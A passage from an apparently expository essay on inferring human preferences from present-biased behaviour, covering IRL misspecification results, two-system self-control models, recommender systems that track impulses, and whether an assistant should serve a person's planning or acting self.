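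Hong and colleagues apply this to a person who discounts exponentially with factor γ₁ while the learner assumes γ₂. With n actions and rewards no larger than M, the difference in behaviour is at most

2nM × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the model's predictions and the person's actions. It is 0 if the model is exactly right and about 1.4 if the person always takes one of four actions that the model treats as equally likely. With four actions, M = 1, γ₁ = 0.8 and γ₂ = 0.9, the bound is 40, so it guarantees very little in this case.

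When the effort of exercise in the gym problem is fixed at 16 and α = 1, Skalse and Abate's sophisticated agent buys a membership 27% of the time at any enjoyment below 32, and 84% of the time just above it. This violates the log-concavity condition, because a curve that bends downwards everywhere can't stay level and then jump. Time-consistent agents can violate the condition too, as an example from Hong and colleagues shows, but the behaviour of these agents doesn't jump in this way.

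In Hong and colleagues' experiments, errors in the inferred rewards shrank as the model of the planner improved. The experiments covered simulated biases, including short-sightedness, and a game in which 10 people tried to land a spacecraft. However, the learner in the game had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and people's main mistake was to misjudge gravity. The game therefore doesn't show how well the method would work when people face temptation.

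In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a learner with almost the right discount factor isn't guaranteed to infer rewards that lead to similar policies. They had presumed that it would in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, if both rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite order. At 0.5, the two are nearly unrelated. In any environment where actions affect what happens next, a learner whose exponential discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

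This happens because the hidden loan from the gym example can outweigh all the other rewards even when the two discount factors are close.

Skalse and Abate found the same sensitivity to errors about the outcomes of actions. For example, suppose a person on a slippery grid who tries to move right is equally likely to go right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Each action can then have the same expected value under two different reward functions, even though, if she didn't slip, one would reward her for going right and the other for going left. A learner that wrongly assumed she didn't slip could infer the opposite of what she wanted.

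The optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which rules out hidden loans. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring errors by the numerical difference between rewards, because two very small reward functions can be close and still rank all policies in opposite order. Their theorem describes the worst case over all possible rewards, however, so the harm a small error about discounting can do depends on what the learner already knows about the rewards.

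A wrong noise parameter α does not cause this harm. Softmax choices depend only on α multiplied by the rewards, so a learner that assumes half the true α infers rewards twice as large, which rank all plans the same way. This also holds for naive and sophisticated agents, because their values scale with their rewards. The error matters if the learner already knows the size of some reward, such as the price of a membership. Assuming no noise, as the exact planner did, is a much more serious error.

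### The wrong discount function

None of these bounds covers the most likely mistake about a present-biased person, which is to assume that she discounts exponentially when she discounts hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate still listed wrong discount functions as future work in 2025.

For example, suppose a learner watches the naive agent in the gym problem, which buys a membership 73% of the time and then exercises on 27% of its visits. The learner knows that α = 1, that going home has a reward of 0 and that exercising has a reward of −16. It infers the rewards for buying and for the later enjoyment, then recommends the plan with the highest undiscounted total reward.

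| The learner assumes | Buying | Enjoyment | Recommended plan | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic and naive (correct) | −1 | 30 | Buy and exercise | 13 |
| Hyperbolic and sophisticated | 1 | 30 | Buy and exercise | 13 |
| No discounting | 1 | 15 | Buy and go home | −1 |

All three sets of rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly. The learner that assumes no discounting infers the card-lover's rewards, and its advice is worse than telling the agent to stay at home, which would give 0.

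Getting the agent's foresight wrong causes a smaller error here. The learner mistakes a fee for a pleasure, but it still infers the right enjoyment, because naive and sophisticated agents face the same choice once they have a membership. Foresight matters more when the person's main decision depends on how she expects to behave later. A learner that assumed Beth was naive couldn't explain her detour as a way to avoid the donut shop. It would have to infer that she wanted noodles, enjoyed the walk or had made a mistake.

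### Lapses that come from something else

Apart from the 10 people who played the landing game, the evidence on wrong planners so far comes from simulations and theory published before 2025. Recent work adds new explanations for apparent lapses, including inattention, which *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies. If a driver crosses a patch of ice because she didn't notice it, a learner that assumes full attention may infer that she likes ice. The paper tests standard IRL on simulated drivers of this kind, allowing it to add a bonus for driving over ice and to adjust the noise and the discount rate. IRL that doesn't model a limitation can thus attribute its effects to a preference the agent doesn't have, or to impatience.

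Villin and colleagues (2026) analysed the case where a flawed demonstrator's behaviour fits a reward function close to her true one. The learned rewards then do about as well in new environments as that nearby reward function, and more demonstrations cannot remove the remaining error. This result is not very reassuring for the gym problem, where the learner that assumed no discounting inferred only half the true enjoyment. A simple planner may be good enough in tasks with little temptation, such as the driving and road-crossing that Kim and colleagues studied.

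People also make poor choices because they don't yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning her own preferences, under two assumptions about how she learns.

The weaker assumption is that her average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best for her, but not how much she values the others. For example, someone who always takes the same exercise class may like only that class, or may like all of them equally. The observer can recommend whichever class she chose last, which does almost as well as her own choices, but it wouldn't know what to recommend if that class closed.

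The stronger assumption is that her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth and that she makes softmax choices based on them. The observer can then infer the rewards from how often she has chosen each option, because her early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. Suppose one of two classes gives her 1 more unit of reward than the other and α = 1, so she eventually chooses it 73% of the time. If she picks at random on her first 20 visits and then knows what she likes, the observer would on average estimate the difference in reward at about 0.78 after 100 visits and 0.98 after 1,000.

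Hong and colleagues had tested a similar case by simulating landing-game players still in training. The errors in the inferred rewards were again small when the players' behaviour was close to the learner's model.

A naive present-biased agent that never learns about itself will skip the gym as often in the hundredth month as in the first. If a person's lapses become rarer, the person may have been learning. If they persist, present bias or a real dislike of exercise is more likely.

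This test can fail if a person is both naive and able to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume no discounting, so their guarantees don't cover this case. Someone who notices that she never uses her gym membership may stop buying one. An observer who assumed that she was only learning about her tastes would conclude that she had found out she didn't like exercise, when she had learned that she wouldn't go.

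## Models with two simultaneous systems instead of a sequence of selves

The agents described so far have a single ranking of their options at any moment, and their self-control problems arise because that ranking changes over time. But someone who reaches for a donut while wishing she wouldn't seems to be in conflict at one moment. A second family of models explains this conflict by assuming that two systems influence each choice at once. One responds mainly to immediate rewards, while the other also takes later rewards into account and can restrain the first, though the restraint itself lowers the agent's utility.

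### From planner and doer to a cost of self-control

Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 planner-doer model was an early model of this kind, but it covered only saving. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) extended the idea to other decisions. Its long-run self is patient, while each short-run self lives for one period and cares only about that period. Both get the same utility from what happens within a period. The long-run self can change the short-run self's preferences before the short-run self acts, but doing so lowers utility for both.

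Fudenberg and Levine proved that this game has the same solutions as an ordinary maximisation problem. The person chooses actions to maximise discounted utility minus a cost of self-control, which depends on the immediate utility she forgoes. In their applications the solution is unique, whereas the game between successive selves can have several equilibria.

The short-run self doesn't care about later periods, so decisions that affect only the future require almost no self-control. A person who withdraws money from the bank in one period and spends it in another therefore saves as much as someone without a self-control problem. But if she unexpectedly receives a small sum in cash, she spends all of it. The model can also explain why people find temptations harder to resist while doing another mental task, because the task could raise the cost of self-control.

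Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, point out that these predictions depend too much on the length of a period. A commitment made one period before a temptation can be very valuable, but one made in the same period is worthless, whether a period is a minute or a month. They corrected this by letting the short-run self care about the future, though less than the long-run self does. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is also too sensitive to the length of a period.

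### Kale tomorrow, a donut today

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) adapts these ideas to IRL. Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking system 1 and slow, deliberate thinking system 2. In the paper's model, system 1 has reward function r₁ and discount factor γ₁, and system 2 has r₂ and γ₂, with γ₁ < γ₂. System 2 chooses the action, but it incurs a control cost of ψ for each unit of value that system 1 loses relative to its own best action.

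His example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. For system 1, the donut is worth 1 and the kale 0. For system 2, the donut is worth −1 and the kale 1. If she is about to eat, the donut needs no self-control, so its overall value is −1, while the kale's is 1 − ψ. She therefore chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2.

If she chooses today what to eat tomorrow, the donut is worth −γ₂ and the kale γ₂ − ψγ₁, so she chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. This limit is higher than the one for what she eats today, because delay weakens system 1's preference for the donut more than system 2's preference for the diet. If ψ lies between the two limits, she eats a donut today and commits to kale for tomorrow.

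For a snack t steps away, the same reasoning gives a limit of 2(γ₂/γ₁)^t. The table uses γ₁ = 0.6, γ₂ = 0.99 and ψ = 5, the values from Peysakhovich's experiments.

| Steps until she eats | Kale's advantage for system 2 | Control cost of kale | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | Donut |
| 1 | 1.98 | 3.00 | Donut |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.80 | Kale |
| 3 | 1.94 | 1.08 | Kale |

### What system 1 foresees

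In a longer problem, the control cost depends on what system 1 expects to happen after the current action. Peysakhovich borrows the words "naive" and "sophisticated" to describe this foresight, not the person's knowledge of her future preferences.

A naive system 1 expects to choose every action from the next step onwards. The control cost of an action is ψ times the difference between system 1's value for its best action and its value for the given action, with both values calculated under that expectation. A program can find the person's policy by solving two ordinary planning problems, first system 1's as if system 2 didn't exist, then system 2's with the control cost subtracted from r₂ at every step.

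A sophisticated system 1 correctly predicts what the person will do. The control cost is then ψ times the value that system 1 loses when she follows her whole plan instead of system 1's best plan. System 2 therefore prefers plans with a high V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the plan's values to the two systems. Because the systems discount differently, the algorithm needs a separate value function for each. In every state it picks the action with the highest combined value, updates both functions and repeats.

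Sometimes no policy is best for the combined objective from every starting point. The dieter's best plan two steps ahead is to eat kale, but her best choice on the spot is a donut. Although Peysakhovich describes the result as the optimal policy, the algorithm looks for a policy in which each choice is best given that the same policy will govern later choices. This makes the whole person sophisticated in the earlier sense.

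Peysakhovich illustrates the difference with a person who can stop or go on at each of two steps. If she goes on both times, she gets a donut. Suppose ψ = 0.5, with the same discount factors and donut rewards as before. At the second step she would stop and incur a control cost of 0.5, because the donut is worse.

With a naive system 1, the penalty for stopping at the first step is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The penalty for going on and stopping at the second step is 0.5, which system 2 discounts to 0.495, so she stops at once. With a sophisticated system 1, the penalty is 0.3 under both plans because system 1 foresees losing the same donut either way, so she has no reason to stop early.

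The same thing happened when Peysakhovich simulated a person on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 alone would have gone to the donut, and system 2 alone would have taken the shortest path to the kale. Both combined agents went around the donut to reach the kale. The one with a naive system 1 kept well away from the donut, while the one with a sophisticated system 1 passed one step from it.

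### Inferring two reward functions

Peysakhovich inverts the model using maximum likelihood. Like Evans and colleagues' learner, his program calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each guess at the rewards, but it uses no prior and keeps only the guess that makes those actions most probable.

This is slow because every guess requires solving the planning problem again. Search methods that improve a guess by small steps got stuck on poor answers. Peysakhovich instead used differential evolution, which keeps a population of guesses and combines them to make new ones.

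He simulated agents of both kinds on the grid, with 50 noisy paths from every possible starting square, and fitted three models to each set of paths. He gave the learners the true discount factors.

| Model fitted | Paths from an agent with a naive system 1 | Paths from an agent with a sophisticated system 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | Wrong: the agent likes donuts | Wrong: the agent likes donuts |
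| Two systems, naive system 1 | Correct: only system 1 likes donuts | Wrong |
| Two systems, sophisticated system 1 | Correct order of preferences | Correct: only system 1 likes donuts |

Ordinary IRL inferred the wrong rewards because agents that started near the donut ate it, and a model with one reward function can explain this only by giving the donut a positive reward. An assistant that used this model to decide whether a person would rather have a donut or nothing would offer her the donut. By system 2's standards, she would then receive a reward of −1 instead of 0. The assistant is hypothetical, but the experiment did produce these wrong rewards.

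More flexible rewards wouldn't necessarily have exposed the mistake. An agent with a naive system 1 behaves exactly like an exponential discounter whose reward for each action is r₂ minus the control cost. Ordinary IRL could therefore reproduce this agent's behaviour perfectly if it could give every move on every square its own reward. But it would treat the control cost of walking past a donut as a dislike of certain squares, so it would predict badly once someone moved the donut.

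### Watching one more video

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or articles a platform shows each user, have a similar problem with real people. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect system 1, so algorithms trained to predict them learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection.

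Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take them away. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl, and a platform has the same problem even if its only goal is to make its users happy.

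In their model, a person looks at one item after another. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Every item also takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. With probability p, which they call the content's moreishness, an item appeals to system 1 and the person moves on to the next one automatically. System 2 can end the session only when system 1 isn't engaged. The expected results of a visit are:

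- Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Net utility to system 2 = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items that system 2 wanted and the second covers the items that followed. System 2 knows how visits usually go, so it avoids the platform if the net utility is negative.

Suppose that v = 3 and W = 1, and compare two feeds:

| | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Net utility |
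|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying feed | 0.75 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Moreish feed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Session lengths average five items and have the same distribution in both cases, because swapping p and q changes only the order of the two phases. A platform that recorded only session lengths could not tell which feed it was running, however many users it had.

Experiments on the feed can mislead the platform too. If the platform makes the second feed even more moreish, raising p to 0.8, sessions lengthen to an average of six items. The user's net utility is then zero, and with any further increase in p the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit. But some moreishness can make users better off if the more moreish content is also more valuable to system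 2.

### Data that tell the systems apart

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several other kinds of data. The number of people who visit at all is informative because system 2 decides whether to visit. In the example, people visit the moreish feed only if their time elsewhere is worth no more than 1.2 per item, compared with 2.4 for the satisfying feed. If satisfaction in surveys rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform can also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed, much as a researcher compares a plan with an action.

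Changes to the interface work somewhat like an exclusion restriction. A suggested break gives system 2 a chance to take over, so if many people leave right after one, system 1 was probably keeping them there. If autoplay raises the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these conclusions depend on the designer's assumptions about what the change does, which the data alone can't supply.

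Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the times at which people come back. They assume that every session makes further visits more likely for a while, through a moreish effect that fades fast and a useful effect that fades slowly. The rate of visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁ρ₁ exp(−ρ₁(t − t′)) + a₂ρ₂ exp(−ρ₂(t − t′))]

The sum is over the times t′ of all earlier sessions, and μ is the rate of visits that no earlier session prompted. A session directly prompts a₁ further visits through its moreishness and a₂ through its usefulness, and these effects fade at rates ρ₁ and ρ₂ respectively. In most of the simulations, ρ₁ = 4 and ρ₂ = 1, so after one unit of time 2% of the moreish effect and 37% of the useful effect remain.

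Agarwal and colleagues proved that visit times and the content of each session are enough to determine a person's tastes in both respects if the two rates differ. They also assumed that the platform knows every item's features, shows varied enough content, and doesn't let the timing of a person's past visits affect what it shows. Many real recommenders would violate the last condition because they respond to each user's history.

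In simulations, recommending by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible utility, while recommending by usefulness and moreishness combined achieved only slightly more than half as much when the two conflicted even slightly. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the estimates of people's tastes were very poor. One simulation used about a million sessions for a single user, or 280 years of visits at ten a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, but they haven't tested the model on real users.

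The data can at most separate a fast effect from a slow one. It is an assumption that the slow effect reflects what people value, and this assumption fails when someone has a lasting habit they would like to break. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction from their model.

Ratings offer another way to separate the two systems. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) assumes that people both choose and rate an item by a weighted average of its lasting value, or enrichment, and its temptation, but give enrichment more weight when rating. Suppose enrichment gets 75% of the weight in ratings and 25% in choices. If a film scores 6 when someone rates it and 2 when she chooses, its enrichment is 8 and its temptation is 0. If ratings reflected enrichment alone, the same scores would imply an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of about 0.7.

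The most enriching film isn't always the best recommendation, because a person may keep putting off watching it. One of these researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues' method therefore also estimates how likely a person is to choose each item over other activities. It outperformed recommendations based on ratings or clicks alone, including in a test with real film ratings. But the researchers had to simulate the clicks in that test and used their own model to predict what people would watch, so the test doesn't show that real users would benefit.

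Recent papers differ on which actions express system 2's preferences. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long, so a click would be good evidence of what someone values. This seems wrong for clickbait, where the click itself is impulsive.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) concludes that recommenders will have to ask people about their second-order preferences (preferences about which desires to act on), because behavioural data can't reveal them. This is right about data on session lengths, but too strong if it also covers return visits or reactions to a break, which can be informative under suitable assumptions. Asking also looks practical. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults arranged news feeds for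 imagined people according to those people's stated values. The results suggest that ranking by stated preferences could usefully complement ranking by engagement.

### Two systems or many selves

The two kinds of model are identical in the special case where both systems have the same rewards R, system 1 gives no weight to future rewards (γ₁ = 0), and it is sophisticated in Peysakhovich's sense. The person then chooses the action with the highest (1 + ψ)R + γ₂V₂, where V₂ is the expected value of the next state. Dividing by 1 + ψ gives the rule for a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 1/(1 + ψ) and δ = γ₂, so no record of choices could distinguish the two people. For example, ψ = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5.

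Their predictions differ in other cases. A sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounter won't give up anything to remove a temptation she knows she would resist, but a person with a naive system 1 may, because resisting itself lowers her utility. In the example with two chances to stop, stopping early left her 0.195 better off even though she would never have eaten the donut.

Repeated temptations can also distinguish the models. Suppose giving in lowers a person's utility by 5 units on net, and each day of resisting lowers it by 1. In a two-system model, she would resist an offer made once but not one repeated every day until she accepts. A naive quasi-hyperbolic discounter who would refuse the single offer would also refuse the daily one, because she expects to refuse it again tomorrow. Fudenberg and Levine show that if self-control draws on a limited mental resource, a person may even resist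 for a while and then give in, although the temptation hasn't changed.

This flexibility makes the models harder to identify. A second reward function doubles the number of unknown rewards without adding any data. The learner also can't separate ψ from the scale of r₁, because doubling r₁ and halving ψ leaves every choice the same. Similarly, Fudenberg and Levine found that you can't tell from choices whether rising costs of self-control come from how people use up the mental resource, how it recovers or what it is worth.

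In the dieter's case, the log odds of choosing kale t steps ahead are α(2γ₂^t − ψγ₁^t). If the learner knows α and both discount factors, choices at two distances are enough to separate the two systems' preferences, provided the discount factors differ. If they are equal, the expression becomes α(2 − ψ)γ₂^t, and a dieter with ψ = 5 looks exactly like someone without conflict who prefers donuts by 3 units. Agarwal and colleagues need two different rates of fading for the same reason.

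A two-system model gives a learner designed to help someone a single ranking to follow, because system 2 persists and ranks plans the same way every day. Successive selves disagree, so with them the learner has to decide whose ranking to follow. Peysakhovich considers this a major advantage of two-system models, provided we assume that system 2's utility is the person's true utility, which data on the person's choices cannot establish.

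The target is also ambiguous. The long-run self in Fudenberg and Levine's model enjoys the donut as much as the short-run self does, whereas r₂ in the dieter's example reflects only the breach of the diet. The target must also either include or exclude the effort of self-control. With ψ = 1.5, the dieter will choose kale over a donut in front of her. This choice is worth 1 by r₂ alone but −0.5 after subtracting the control cost, which makes it worse than having no snack. Kale with no donut in sight is worth 1 on either measure.

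## Whose preferences the learner should serve: the planner's or the doer's

Suppose a learner has inferred the gym member's rewards, discounting and foresight exactly. These explain that she bought the membership because she meant to exercise, and went home because the effort weighed more heavily on the day. But they don't determine whether helping her means getting her to exercise or leaving her alone. Skalse and Abate ask the same question about their gym example, and point out that once preferences change over time, there is no longer one clear sense in which one policy is "better" than another.

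### What existing learners serve

Researchers who build these learners have mostly chosen to serve the planner's preferences. Evans and colleagues compare restaurants by their total undiscounted utility. They conclude that someone who chose donuts twice and the cafe once probably prefers the cafe, in the sense that it would bring her more utility in total, even though the donut was better by the values she acted on at the door of the donut shop.

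Shah and colleagues also serve the planner's preferences when they score inferred rewards by planning optimally with them. If a naive demonstrator gives in to a small reward on the way to a large one, a learner that stopped at the small reward would score badly, even though it gave her what she chose. Peysakhovich assumes that the learner should serve system 2.

The behaviour did not require the designers to make these choices. In *Behavioral Public Economics*, Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) use the quasi-hyperbolic model to explain why. Economists usually treat δ as part of what a person wants and β as a bias. But someone could equally hold that people are happiest living in the moment and tend to over-intellectualise when they plan ahead, so the error lies in their plans. Both readings use the same equations and predict the same choices. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present focus"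 to "present bias" because calling the behaviour a bias presumes that it is a mistake.

### Five targets and one gym

A learner that wants to help a present-biased person could aim at any of these:

- **The long-run criterion.** Value outcomes as the person would without present bias. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, this means setting β to 1 and keeping δ.
- **The earliest self's plan.** Rank outcomes as she ranked them at the start.
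- **Agreement among selves.** Call one outcome better than another only if some self prefers it and no self objects.
- **The doer's wish.** Give her what she wants when she acts.
- **Her considered statement.** Ask her what she wants, and follow the answer.

The gym agent discounts hyperbolically, so it has no β to set to 1. But hyperbolic discounting weights neighbouring steps almost equally when they are far in the future, so the agent's ranking approaches the undiscounted ranking. The table therefore uses undiscounted totals for the long-run criterion.

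| Judged by | Buy and exercise | Go straight home | Buy, then go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | 13 | 0 | −1 |
| The self who decides whether to buy | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The self at the gym, from then on | −1 | – | 0 |

The long-run criterion and the earliest self's plan agree here, but they wouldn't if exercise brought less enjoyment. With an enjoyment of 24 instead of 30, buying and exercising is worth 7 without discounting, but −1 to the self who decides whether to buy. To the self one step earlier, it is worth about 0.17. The earliest self's preference can therefore depend on when the model starts. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, start their model with a date on which nothing happens, so that the first self has no immediate reward or cost.

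The self who buys the gym membership prefers exercising to going straight home, but the self at the gym objects to exercising, so a learner cannot rank these two outcomes by agreement among the selves. It can rank what the naive agent actually does, buying the membership and then going home, below going straight home, because the first self is worse off and no later self gains anything from the unused membership. The learner can therefore conclude that the naive agent made a bad purchase without deciding whether it should exercise.

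The same is true of some procrastination. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's cinema example, a naive student puts off her report for three weeks and ends up worse off even by her first-week self's valuation. Writing the report at once would have meant missing a film worth 3 to that self, while the delay means missing the Johnny Depp film, which that self values at 6.5. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that most of their welfare comparisons are roughly like this, with one outcome better from all of a person's vantage points.

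A learner that served the doer would also have to decide whether to correct the agent's forecasts. If the learner grants each of the naive agent's wishes as it arises, the agent buys a membership and goes home, which gives it −1. If the learner first tells the agent that it will go home, and the agent believes this, it doesn't buy the membership.

Asking the person may not settle which preferences to serve, since she will say one thing a week before going to the gym and another once she is there. Her answers can also conflict on the same day. In a study of white-collar workers that Ericson and Laibson report, 68 of every 100 said they saved too little for retirement, but only 24 of those 68 planned to save more within the next two months, and only 3 of the 24 did so within four months. An assistant that followed their opinions would have raised contributions for 68 people, one that followed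 their plans for 24, and one that waited for them to act for 3. Asking about second-order preferences, as *Recommended Selves* proposed, comes closer to asking a person how she would settle the conflict.

### The case for the planner

O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that welfare comparisons for people with present bias are problematic in principle, but they consider the long-run perspective the natural one in most situations. They mean how a person would now want to behave in the future, if fully informed.

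Economists who set β to 1 often defend this choice by arguing that the resulting preferences are the ones that persist. On each of the thirty days before day 30, for example, a quasi-hyperbolic discounter gives day 31 a weight of δ relative to day 30. On day 30 she lowers this weight to βδ, but she still applies δ to each later pair of consecutive days. She therefore favors the present each day but would prefer that her later selves not do so.

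The gym agent shows the same pattern. From n steps away, exercising is worth −16/(1 + n) + 30/(2 + n). This is 2 from one step away, 2.17 from two, 2 from three, and positive from every greater distance, but it is −1 at n = 0, when the agent has to exercise.

Counting selves in this way doesn't settle the question, because the outvoted self is the one that has to make the effort, and we can add as many earlier selves as we like by starting the count earlier. Caliendo and Findley make the better argument that the doers themselves may prefer the planner's rule if it binds all of them.

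In one of their examples, a tree bears a fruit each day, which tastes good if eaten at once and better if left to ripen for a day. Suppose an unripe fruit is worth 1 and a ripe one 2, with β = 0.4 and δ = 1. The owner always eats the fruit unripe, because a ripe one tomorrow is worth only 0.8 to her today. If the tree bears just one fruit, a rule that made her wait would leave her worse off by her own judgment that day. If it bears two fruits on successive days, waiting for both is worth 0.4 × (2 + 2) = 1.6 on the first day, while eating both unripe is worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. She would then accept a rule that made her wait both times, because on the first day she values the gain from waiting tomorrow more than the loss from waiting today.

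Her later selves prefer the rule too. Caliendo and Findley proved that for any β in this example, all the selves favour the rule once the tree bears fruit for long enough. More days are required if present bias is stronger or if ripening adds less value. If a ripe fruit is only a third better than an unripe one, six days of decisions are required instead of three.

This argument applies only partly to the gym. Suppose a membership covers two visits, two steps apart. At the first visit, exercising both times is worth −1 + 2.17 = 1.17, so the first self would accept a rule to always exercise. At the last visit, there is no later self to restrain, and exercising is again worth −1. The last self would accept the rule only if it also valued the earlier visit, which brought a net benefit of 14. A weight of just over 1/14 on past rewards would be enough. But as Bernheim and Taubinsky point out,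 choices can't reveal how much people care about their past, because nobody can choose their past.

The case for the planner is stronger for habits than for single decisions. Someone who skips the gym every week is acting on a series of wishes that she would give up at most other times, while someone who skips it once may have wanted an evening off.

### Which choices may overrule others

Critics of the long-run criterion object to giving one self authority over the rest. Caliendo and Findley quote Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who thought it odd to protect the interests of "nonexistent former selves". The choice of which self to serve can also matter outside software. As Rasmusen (2012) explains, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed how cigarette taxes can raise welfare in a model that measures welfare by the first self's utility.

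In 2009, Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that avoids ranking the selves. Bernheim describes it as defining welfare directly in terms of choice, without assumptions about hidden objectives. The analyst first decides which of a person's choices deserve deference. One option is then better than another only if, in those choices, she never picks the second when the first is available. If her choices conflict, the analyst does not rank the two options.

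Bernheim and Taubinsky illustrate this with Norma, who prefers salad when she chooses her lunch in advance and pizza when she chooses at lunchtime. Suppose she would need to be paid $0.74 to switch to pizza in advance, and $0.49 to switch to salad at lunchtime. If both kinds of choice count, she is better off with salad and $0.50 than with pizza, and better off with pizza and $0.75 than with salad. Without a payment, her two choices conflict, so they don't determine which lunch is better for her.

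The same method applies to the gym agent that already has a membership. On the day, it would exercise in return for any immediate treat worth more than 1. When it was deciding whether to buy the membership, it would have given up its plan to exercise only for a treat worth more than 4 on the day of the visit, because a treat of 4 feels like 2 from that distance. Both selves therefore prefer exercising with a treat of 1.5 to going home without one, so the method ranks it as better. The method still can't rank exercising without a treat against going home without one. If we also count choices made from further away, the treat needed to give up exercise rises towards 14, and the range of cases the method can't rank widens.

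An analyst can narrow this range by showing that some of the choices are mistakes. Bernheim and Taubinsky count a choice as a mistake only if the person chooses differently in some other version of the decision and her original choice rests on a misunderstanding of her options or their consequences. A difference of opinion about what makes a good life isn't enough.

By this test, the naive gym member's mistake was buying the membership, not skipping the gym. She bought it because she wrongly predicted that she would exercise, but when she skipped the gym, she knew exactly how much effort exercise would take and its benefits. Bernheim and Taubinsky, however, advise some caution about discarding naive choices, since a model of naivety may fit a person's behaviour without describing how she thinks.

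The test gives a different result for some addictions. Bernheim and Rangel argue from brain research that addictive substances disrupt a system that learns to predict rewards from cues, so that it overestimates the reward when an addict encounters a cue associated with the drug. Bernheim and Rangel therefore disregard choices made in the presence of such cues. This supports siding with the smoker who, when away from cigarettes, wishes to quit, but the mechanism is specific to addiction. Bernheim and Taubinsky find little comparable evidence that people misunderstand their options in other decisions with immediate consequences.

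A person chooses in advance whether to restrict her later options, so her choice reflects only the planner's preferences and can't settle whether the learner should serve the planner or the doer. If an assistant asks Norma in the morning whether to hide the pizza menu, it will learn what she prefers in the morning. Treating her answer as proof that she really wants the salad assumes that the planner's preferences are the ones the learner should serve.

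A deeper objection is that there may be no consistent planner to serve. In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised behavioural economists for picturing people as rational inner agents trapped inside an error-prone psychology. They argued that there is no reason to expect consistent preferences to remain once the errors are removed. Choices made well in advance vary in ways that are hard to call errors. In an example from Bernheim and Taubinsky, a man choosing lunch for a week later may order differently at 1pm, just after eating, than at 4pm, when he is hungry. They also cite studies in which the weather affected decisions that had no immediate consequences, and note that there is no objective reason to treat either rain or sunshine as the source of bias.

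These criticisms show that the planner's preferences are not the person's "true" preferences by default, but they don't rule out giving those preferences priority. A learner can average the preferences she has when planning in different moods, and it can put the plan first because she asked it to or because the plan has lasted, without claiming to have found a rational agent inside her. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also doesn't rank the options when the planner and the doer disagree, which is when an assistant needs a ranking. A researcher can leave the options unranked, but an assistant that does nothing at the gym door lets the doer decide.

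Ericson and Laibson suggest looking at the paternalistic policies that voters seem to demand, such as compulsory saving for retirement, for evidence about what people want for themselves. This evidence is ambiguous because people predict others' procrastination more accurately than their own, and may therefore support such policies to restrain other people.

### The case for the doer

The planner can easily be strict about an evening a month away because the planner doesn't have to do the exercise, and the plan may leave out things that matter on the day. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people on their deathbeds rarely regret having spent too little time at the office. They raise the possibility that economists who favour the long-run criterion are successful workaholics imposing their own values on others, which they call "type-A paternalism".

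The doer also knows more than the planner. In another version of the lunch example, Norma has no present bias, but salad is worth 6 to her on happy days and 1 on sad ones, while pizza is always worth 4. She is happy on 70% of days. If she has to order one dish in advance, she will choose salad, which is worth 4.5 on average. If she can change her order at lunchtime, she will switch to pizza on the 30% of days when she is sad. Switching raises her average to 5.4, although it looks like a lapse. An assistant that held her to the salad would leave her worse off by an average of 0.9 per lunch.

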